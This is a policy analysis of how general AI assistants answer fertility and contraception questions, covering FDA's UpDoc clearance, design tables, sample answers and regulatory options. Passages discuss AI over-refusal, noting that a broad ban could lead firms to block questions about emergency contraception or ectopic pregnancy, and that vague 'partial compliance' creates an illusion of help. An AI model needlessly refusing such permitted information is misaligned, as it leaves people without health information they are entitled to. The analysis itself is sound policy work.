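UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared software to use "patient-facing large language models". The Congressional Research Service had said on 10 June, two weeks before the announcement, that no such authorisation existed. A spokesperson for FDA's parent department contradicted UpDoc more directly in September, telling MedTech Dive that the agency had still not authorised any such software.

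FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database confirms that the agency cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, under number K253281. Innolitics first said the June announcement might refer to a newer clearance, but McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and a note by another law firm, Steptoe, trace it to the December one. Neither of FDA's summaries mentions artificial intelligence or a language model, so the company is the only source for the claim that the agent uses one.

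FDA's definition of a generative device probably explains the rest. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a working paper for an FDA advisory committee, counts a device as generative only if that kind of AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Since fixed rules produce UpDoc's doses, FDA could regard the language model as only a way of entering data. That reading is arguable, because the paper also counts models that "directly enable" a device's output, and the agent delivers the instructions. FDA doesn't seem to have explained its view.

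UpDoc may also be missing from FDA's public list of AI devices because the agency compiles the list mainly by looking for AI terms in summaries and classifications, and UpDoc's summaries contain none. It is safest to say that FDA has cleared a device whose maker says it uses a language model for conversation, but has not acknowledged authorising one in which generative AI makes the medical decision.

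#### The same design for contraception

A firm could copy this structure for request E. The model would collect period dates and temperatures and read them back, and a fixed fertility algorithm would mark the day as fertile or not. The special controls for contraception apps would still require clinical evidence of effectiveness, so the firm could not expect to skip clinical testing as UpDoc did unless its algorithm already had that evidence.

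The contraception function would need its own screen so that users could tell its answers from ordinary chat. The firm must also record how each of the assistant's other functions affects the device, even if it has no effect. FDA can examine those records during an inspection, according to Innolitics' *Multiple Device Functions Impact on FDA Submissions*.

Developers would also face limits on updates. FDA agreed in advance to some changes to UpDoc, such as new insulins and screen layouts, provided that the "deterministic insulin dosing logic" stays intact. Replacing a language model is not one of those changes. A firm that changes its general model every few weeks would probably have to keep an older one running for the medical function.

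This rigour would require users to answer screening questions, and the example user, who has logged only five cycles, might not pass. If she then asks the same question in the ordinary chat window, the assistant must not give her the answer that the medical function withheld. Developers could measure how often people fail the screening and ask again elsewhere by logging these cases.

### A design for the six requests

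The table is for a firm that has no authorisation and doesn't want to offer a medical device. It combines storing data, providing general education and refusing some requests.

| Request | Permitted answer | Wording | When to refer | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Store these dates | Save, correct and repeat entries | "Saved: period began on 31 May. Is that right?" | Not needed for storage | Dates, until she deletes them |
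| B. Show me the trend | Chart her entries and count the days | "Your last five cycles lasted 27 to 33 days." | She says a change worries her | Dates and temperatures, with no ovulation label |
| C. What could be causing this pain? | General causes, urgent signs, help preparing for a visit | "Pelvic pain has many causes. These signs need care now." | Severe or one-sided pain, faintness or possible pregnancy: urgent care | Only the pain entries she asks to save |
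| D. Which days are best for conceiving? | General advice without dates | "Sex every two to three days avoids having to predict ovulation." | Absent or very irregular periods, or a year of trying (six months from age 35) | Nothing new |
| E. Is tonight safe without contraception? | The same refusal every night, with practical help | "I can't tell you that any night is safe." | Unprotected sex already: pharmacist or clinic at once | Nothing, including in memory |
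| F. Should I change the dose of my medicine? | Repeat the prescribed dose; explain whom to ask | "Please ask your pharmacist or prescriber before changing it." | Any proposed change; emergency care for a severe reaction | The prescribed dose, if she asks to save it |

Row D is the weakest. The general advice will do little for a couple who can have sex only at certain times, perhaps because one of them works away. A clinic or an ovulation test would help them more. For row C, the assistant has to ask each time whether the user might be pregnant, because it keeps no record of this.

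### Two answers to request E

Suppose she asks on day 18 of the 33-day cycle, one of her most fertile days. A good answer would be:

> I can't tell you that tonight is safe, and you can't tell from your period dates either. If you don't want to get pregnant, I recommend using a condom or another contraceptive, or not having sex, on any day of your cycle. If you've already had unprotected sex, I recommend contacting a pharmacist or clinic about emergency contraception as soon as you can.

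This answer doesn't use her log. Citing her temperature would be more informative and just as safe that night, but "no, because your temperature hasn't risen" implies that the assistant will say yes once it has, and she may come to rely on that. Without authorisation, the firm shouldn't give advice that works as a contraceptive method.

A bad answer would be:

> Based on your last five cycles, you usually ovulate around day 16, so you may be past your most fertile days. Every body is different, so you could use protection if you want to be extra careful. You could also talk to your doctor if you have any concerns.

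The answer treats an average as her ovulation day and makes a condom sound optional, even though it never says yes outright and each sentence sounds responsible. The last sentence doesn't fix this. Innolitics reports that FDA's discussion paper takes the view that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer any less directive.

A notice elsewhere in the product wouldn't correct an inaccurate prediction either. In 2016, the period-tracking app Glow did worst in a study of 30 apps that claimed to predict fertile days. Glow told Fortune (2016) that the researchers should have excluded it because the app warned users not to use it in place of contraceptives, but the warning didn't make its predictions more accurate.

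### Do strict limits drive users to worse tools?

The main objection to refusing E is that the user will ask another source, which may be less careful. There is some evidence that refusals put people off. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people prewritten chatbot replies to requests that could have a harmless or a harmful motive. People liked full answers best, followed by "partial compliance", in which the chatbot gives general information without the useful details and doesn't say that it is refusing. Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

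The objection is plausible but unproven. The experiment measured feelings such as frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, but not whether participants switched to another tool. The requests concerned matters such as offensive jokes and privacy, not health.

The tool a user switches to could well be bad. *Fertile-window misclassification in period-tracking applications and associated pregnancy risk* (Brondolin, Hadengue and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 543,167 cycles, using urine hormone tests to identify the fertile days.

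| Method | Cycles with at least one fertile day marked safe | Predicted pregnancy risk per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-based tracking | 67% | 22% |
| Tracking with temperature | 41% | 9% |
| Authorised contraceptive app | 3% | 0.5% |

For irregular cycles, the predicted risk with calendar tracking rose to 65%. These are modelled risks, not observed pregnancies, and at least one of the researchers works for Natural Cycles, which uses the study to promote regulated apps. Even if the true gap is much smaller, calendar tracking is a poor way to find safe days.

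But an assistant that works from the same dates would have the same weakness, so answering E to keep her away from a calendar app wouldn't help her. The vague reply that people liked in the experiment could be worse than a refusal. Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates "an illusion of compliance". That illusion does little harm when someone wanted a joke, but someone who asked whether tonight is safe may take "you may be past your most fertile days" as a yes.

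The better compromise is for the assistant to state clearly the one thing it won't do and help fully with everything else. The good answer above gives her something to do within the hour, which a bare "I can't help with that" does not. The objection is stronger for request C, because refusing to discuss pelvic pain could leave her without the list of urgent signs, and no single sentence protects her as "use a condom" does for request E.

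### Watching for uses the firm did not plan

Some people will use the assistant for contraception whichever design a firm chooses. The clearest evidence would be a complaint from a user who became pregnant after following its advice. Earlier signs include scheduled monthly prompts for "safe days", customised assistants with names like "Natural Birth Control Coach", and the same question from one account on many nights. The firm should also have clinicians read a sample of real replies, since users rarely complain about a dangerous answer that happened to do no harm.

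Through this monitoring, the firm learns that people use the assistant this way, and a regulator can count that knowledge as evidence of intent. Avoiding monitoring for that reason would be a mistake, because knowledge alone is usually weak evidence and the dangerous answers would continue. The firm's response matters more. Suppose it finds 50,000 requests for safe days in a week. If it tightens the refusal, its records will show that it tried to prevent the use. But if a manager presents those requests as demand for a fertility feature and the firm adds a suggested prompt, the records would support the conclusion that it intended the use.

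The privacy problem is harder to avoid because software has to label these conversations to find them. A stored label such as "asked about unprotected sex, 17 June" is new reproductive data about a named user, which can leak or which a court can demand.

Reviewers would also see many conversations that have nothing to do with contraception. Suppose 500 of every million conversations contain request E, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 475 relevant conversations and 9,995 irrelevant ones, so reviewers would read about 21 unrelated private chats for each relevant one.

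A firm can monitor its assistant with less intrusion into users' privacy by counting types of conversation instead of storing the conversations. The software can classify a conversation while it is open, add one to a weekly total and discard the label without attaching it to an account. From these totals, the firm can see whether requests to predict "safe days", when sex is unlikely to lead to pregnancy, have doubled, or whether a new model refuses them less often. To learn why, the firm can reproduce the problem with invented symptom and fertility diaries, and read real conversations only from users who have agreed to share them or have sent in a complaint.

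A firm can't tell from weekly totals of questions whether one woman has asked on twelve different nights, or whether she became pregnant. If it needs to know, it is close to running the kind of study that the FDA requires for a contraceptive, and it should openly ask its users to join one.

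## What regulators can do

No regulator has told the makers of general assistants which of these designs to use. FDA has come closest with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and FDA states that it is not proposing any policy change or setting out the evidence it will expect from firms. FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

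More important for general assistants, FDA's discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now used in healthcare may lie outside the focus of its device oversight, but gives no examples. The discussion paper's ideas would therefore apply to the example user's chat only after someone had shown that the firm intended a medical use.

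### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering scoring each function on two axes. The first measures how far the software directs the user or takes action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels: information that doesn't direct the user, such as a heart attack or stroke risk score; information that does, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care; action under professional supervision; and fully autonomous action. The second axis measures how severe the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output.

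FDA gives no example about fertility, so placing requests C, D and E takes some analogy.

| Request | How far the answer directs action | How bad an error could be |
|---|---|---|
| C. What could be causing this pain? | Not at all for a general list; clearly if it says the pain can wait | Severe if the cause is an ectopic pregnancy |
| D. Which days are best for conceiving? | Somewhat, because it names days for sex | Limited, usually a lost month |
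| E. Is tonight safe without contraception? | Clearly, because she will act on it that night | Moderate, or severe if pregnancy would endanger her |

C is close to one of FDA's examples. Innolitics reports that FDA places advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain high on the grid, even though it is only information, and places advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low. FDA would also count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, so an assistant that sent every woman with cramps to an emergency department would score badly.

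For E, cautious wording wouldn't move the answer to a safer position. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that FDA sees directiveness as a continuum, and that a more specific or personal output can be more directive even without words such as "should". "You may be past your most fertile days" is both specific and personal. FDA's approach is a better test than the distinction delegates at the UK's AI Airlock workshop drew between "you may have" and "you have". FDA is also considering placing functions higher on the harm axis if patients use them, or if they measure something or process signals, because users often can't check the result. An estimate of ovulation from morning temperatures arguably belongs in both groups.

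The first axis, though, doesn't account for how much harm a wrong answer would do. "Use a condom tonight" directs action as clearly as "you don't need a condom tonight", but does little harm if it is wrong. A regulator who scored E would have to consider which way the assistant errs, as FDA already proposes for advice about seeking care.

FDA also wants to assess conversations as they are likely to unfold, since a chat can begin with information and end with instructions. The example user's chat moves from a temperature chart to a "yes" in answer to a question about tonight. A reviewer who tested each function in a new chat could miss this shift.

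### Testing competence

Nobody can test every question a user might type. FDA has instead proposed an approach modeled on medical training, in which examiners test a doctor on a sample of cases and supervisors then watch her work. A firm would first test its product on benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases, and then confirm the results under realistic conditions. These tests would cover the finished product, not just the underlying model.

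Innolitics lists ten things the benchmarks could cover. Several matter for a cycle log, including noticing implausible values (such as a 61-day cycle), staying within scope when a user pushes, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions and in long conversations. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the firm and the model's developer.

The second stage could take five forms:

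- running the product on records of real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside normal care but nobody acts on its answers;
- conversations with trained actors;
- clinicians' review of its answers in real cases;
- a prospective study, which follows people as they use it.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. For request E, however, only a prospective study can show how many women become pregnant while relying on the assistant. Old diaries in which hormone tests dated ovulation can show whether the assistant identifies the fertile days correctly, but not what couples do on those days.

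The FDA also suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a "median clinician in practice". This comparison could suit C. A typical doctor who knew only five cycle lengths and was asked whether unprotected sex was safe tonight would probably decline to say and recommend contraception. An assistant that met this standard for E would also decline to answer.

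Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also points out that FDA does not discuss how firms should define what a generative device must do, although the pass marks depend on that definition. This gap is wider for a general assistant, whose maker may never have written down what a good answer to request E is.

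### After release and behind the model

FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring after release: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. It asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale. Innolitics strongly supports this approach, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the model and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz notes that FDA has offered the approach in guidance for other devices but has been reluctant to use it in practice. A pilot programme called TEMPO partly adopts it. According to MedTech Dive, participants can collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation, and one of them provides therapy through an AI voice agent.

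The case for the trade is much weaker for contraception than for preparing questions for a doctor. If an assistant answers questions about contraception badly, the first women to use it risk unplanned pregnancies, which they would discover weeks later and might never report.

FDA suggests that a developer whose model is used in other companies' products could voluntarily submit a confidential file on the model's training data, known failures, safeguards and plans for updates. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. This would help a small company whose fertility tracker runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model and who can't otherwise describe that model to FDA in much detail. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

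### The comments and what followed

FDA received more than 500 comments by the end of October, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, supported the two axes but wanted FDA to compare AI with the care patients would actually get. The group's reason is that the alternative in a rural area may be a wait of several months or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). This is a strong argument for letting an assistant discuss pelvic pain but a poor one for letting it answer E, because a woman can buy condoms without waiting for an appointment.

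The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that include makers of general-purpose models. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to decide whether a function is a device before scoring its risk, and to publish worked examples. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead firms to design around them. It also opposes treating a function as riskier just because patients use it, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. By that comparison, E is high risk because no professional sees the answer before the user acts on it.

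Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned about who would be blamed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for how these devices perform. The example user has no doctor in the conversation, so either the company or she herself would be responsible.

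The comments on risk scores and benchmarks matter little for a general assistant if it never counts as a device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. By contrast, the Chamber insists on settling device status first, which would probably exclude most ordinary chatbots from device regulation.

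FDA does not seem to have issued draft guidance since the comment period closed on 19 October. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. Covington warns that that guidance could take months or years. FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years after its 2021 action plan. In the meantime, FDA made policy through individual decisions. It could do so again if a firm applied for authorisation of a contraception function built on a language model.

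### Eight options

Regulators and legislators have several options, and the same six questions apply to each. Does it catch a dangerous answer to request E in an ordinary chat? Does it leave the storage of dates (A) alone? Does it still work after the firm updates its model? Does it protect users' privacy? Does it preserve their access to information? Can regulators do it with the powers they already have?

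#### Keep the present discretion, but write it down

FDA could keep its current approach and publish examples that cover chatbots and menstrual cycles, neither of which appears in its 2022 software guidance. For instance, it could state that it won't enforce device rules against calendar-based estimates of when someone is likely to conceive, but will enforce them against advice about which days are safe for sex without contraception. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that many firms are staying in unregulated areas until FDA explains what it wants, because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig". FDA could act fairly quickly, as it did in January when it revised two guidances without seeking comments first.

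The drawback is that E would still escape regulation whenever the firm had not shown a contraceptive purpose. Written discretion might also make disclaimers more valuable, because firms would know which purposes to avoid mentioning. FDA could limit this by listing the evidence that would override a disclaimer, such as a suggested prompt about fertile days or an alert that the fertile window has opened. A chatbot with neither feature would still escape regulation.

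#### Regulate by actual function or known use

The American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, has pressed for regulators to look beyond a firm's stated intent. In letters to members of Congress on 22 April 2026, its chief executive, John Whyte, argued that regulatory status should depend on "the function of the technology" (*AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*). The letters were about mental health chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to fertility tracking. An older AMA policy on health AI in general says oversight should take account of "intended and reasonably expected use(s)".

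This approach would cover request E wherever a woman typed it, and a company would gain nothing by not mentioning contraception. But a general assistant performs almost any function a user asks for, so a broad version could make it a medical device for every illness. A rule based on what the firm knows would also give firms a reason not to look at how people use their products.

The AMA's phrase "reasonably expected" partly solves the second problem, because a use can be reasonably expected even if the firm refuses to count it. The first problem needs a narrower rule. Legislators could limit it to functions for which regulators already require evidence from specialised products, such as telling a woman which days are safe for unprotected sex.

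#### Regulate only health modes

A health mode is easier to define than a general assistant, and its maker has plainly offered it for health. FDA could require testing of health modes but not of ordinary chat. Testing would also give users a reason to trust these modes more.

Rules that applied only to a health mode would probably miss most of the problem, since the early testers of ChatGPT's health mode mostly asked their health questions outside it. Firms could also avoid the rules by removing the health label. A regulator could address both problems by defining the mode by its connection to medical records or wearables, so that the rules applied wherever the assistant used that data. That would cover someone who linked Apple Health and asked about fertile days during a conversation about recipes, but not the example user, who types in her dates herself.

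#### Set duties by scale of use

Even rare errors affect many people when a product is popular. Legislators could give extra duties to any assistant that more than, say, a million people a week use for health questions. Nobody would have to decide whether a particular chat was medical. Firms with that many users can afford the testing these duties would require, and OpenAI's figures show that ChatGPT is far above that threshold.

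However, size is a crude measure of danger. Suppose a large assistant receives 100,000 versions of request E on fertile nights in a week and answers one in 10,000 dangerously, giving 10 dangerous answers. A small fertility tracker that receives 2,000 such questions and answers one in 100 dangerously gives 20. It is therefore reasonable to place extra duties on large firms because of their scale, but not to exempt small firms that sell fertility advice.

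#### Require incident reports and outside tests, but no review before launch

Regulators could let firms release and update assistants freely but require them to report serious harm and let independent testers examine the product. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the AMA wants mandatory reporting of serious incidents for mental health chatbots. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain test data and carry out parts of an assessment. Even one good independent test of how assistants predict fertile days would help a lot.

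Incident reports would be a weak safeguard on their own because it is so hard to trace an unintended pregnancy to a chatbot's answer. Outside tests can find wrong answers before anyone gets hurt, but legislators would still have to specify what happens when a firm fails one. If the firm could publish a failing result and change nothing, few users would hear about the failure.

#### Bar unregulated medical advice

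Delegates at the AI Airlock workshop recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, and the AMA wants a similar limit on diagnosing and treating mental health conditions. A ban would apply whatever the firm intended, and it would end the advantage that an unregulated assistant has over a regulated one that refuses to answer.

A broad ban would deprive people of much useful information, including those who ask chatbots about subjects they feel uncomfortable discussing with anyone else. A cautious firm might block questions about emergency contraception or the warning signs of an ectopic pregnancy. In the United States, restricting what software may tell people would probably also face a free-speech challenge.

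The ban is much easier to defend if it only stops unauthorised products from telling a particular woman that a particular night is safe for sex without contraception. The assistant could still explain ovulation, discuss her pain and tell her where to get emergency contraception. She would lose only an estimate that the assistant probably couldn't justify.

#### License AI somewhat as clinicians are licensed

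Eric Bressman, a doctor and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues have proposed a licence for clinical AI. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), which reposts a Medscape article, describes the stages: training, equivalent to medical school; closely supervised use, equivalent to residency; then examinations and continuing checks. This approach could suit a general assistant because a medical licence already covers open-ended work without listing every question a doctor may answer.

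Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist quoted in the article, doubts that the comparison holds. A model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another, so passing an exam predicts less about a model than about a person. A study of 21 leading models supports his view. According to Medical Economics, the models reached the right final diagnosis in more than 90% of cases, but more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an adequate list of possible causes, which is what Request C calls for.

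Bressman's proposal is also for tools that doctors use, but nobody supervises a chatbot on the example user's phone. A licence for consumers' assistants would have to be narrower than a doctor's, with a separate exam for contraception and tests designed for the ways models fail. It would then closely resemble the FDA's competency-based evaluation of a single function.

#### Rely on consumer protection, privacy law and liability

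States are already using existing laws against AI companies. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints list dangerous medical advice among the harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters. None of these cases depends on the FDA classifying a chatbot as a medical device, and a court can order a company to change its product as well as pay.

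But these laws mostly work after someone has been hurt, and a deception claim needs a misleading statement. That is easier to show for a chatbot that pretends to be a doctor than for an assistant that doesn't and whose maker has never mentioned fertility, unless the state can rely on general promises of safety. A woman who sued over a pregnancy would also have to show that the answer caused it, which would be hard because no contraceptive is perfect and she may have taken other risks that month. The October suits will test how far a general claim of safety extends to medical answers, but so far they contain only allegations.

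### The options side by side

The table entries are for a reasonably careful version of each option. The last column covers US federal powers, except in the final row, which also covers state powers.

| Option | Catches E in ordinary chat? | Spares A? | Survives model updates? | Protects privacy? | Preserves access to information? | Within existing powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written discretion | Only if the firm shows a contraceptive purpose | Yes | Yes | No effect | Yes | Yes |
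| Actual function or known use | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Risky if firms must monitor users | Mostly, if narrow | Partly |
| Health modes only | No | Mostly | Partly | Little effect | Yes | Mostly |
| Duties by scale | Only at large firms, and depending on the duties | Yes | Yes | Depends on how firms count | Yes | No |
| Reports and outside tests | Finds it but may not stop it | Yes | Yes, if tests are repeated | Good for tests, poor for reports | Yes | Only for devices |
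| Ban on unregulated advice | Yes | Yes, if well defined | Yes | Partly | Poor if broad, good if narrow | No |
| Licensing | Yes, if it covers contraception | Mostly | Only with re-examination | Partly | Partly | Probably not |
| Existing law and liability | Usually after harm | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mostly | Yes |

The entries for known use and existing powers are the easiest to dispute. FDA can already treat function and known use as evidence of intent, and an ambitious regulator could extend the WHOOP letter's reasoning to a list of safe days. But Congress defined a device by its intended use, so FDA can't define one by function instead. The AMA asked Congress, among other things, to direct FDA to clarify which health AI products are devices, which FDA could do today. New legislation may be slow, since Healthcare Dive describes the Trump administration's approach to AI as largely deregulatory.

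Request A is marked "mostly" in three rows because regulating one function affects related ones. The user could still keep her diary, but the firm would have to account for how a lost date affects the regulated advice, which means more testing and paperwork. A badly drafted ban could stop her keeping it at all, if a firm decided that the safest course was to refuse anything about periods.

A firm can't repeat a study of pregnancies each time it updates its model, so a licence or authorisation would need rules about which changes matter. Lawsuits and bans avoid this problem because they concern what the assistant tells people, regardless of the version.

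The effects of these options on privacy are the hardest to predict. Testing assistants with invented diaries exposes no one's data, but an incident report about a pregnancy after bad advice contains some of the most sensitive information a person has. The AMA's call for limits on keeping sensitive conversations conflicts somewhat with its call for monitoring after release. A rule that applies once a firm knows people use its assistant to track symptoms or fertility could push firms to label every chat about sex or periods, unless the rule let them count such chats only as weekly totals. Liability lets the user decide whether to sue, but if she does, the company can seek the rest of her diary as evidence.
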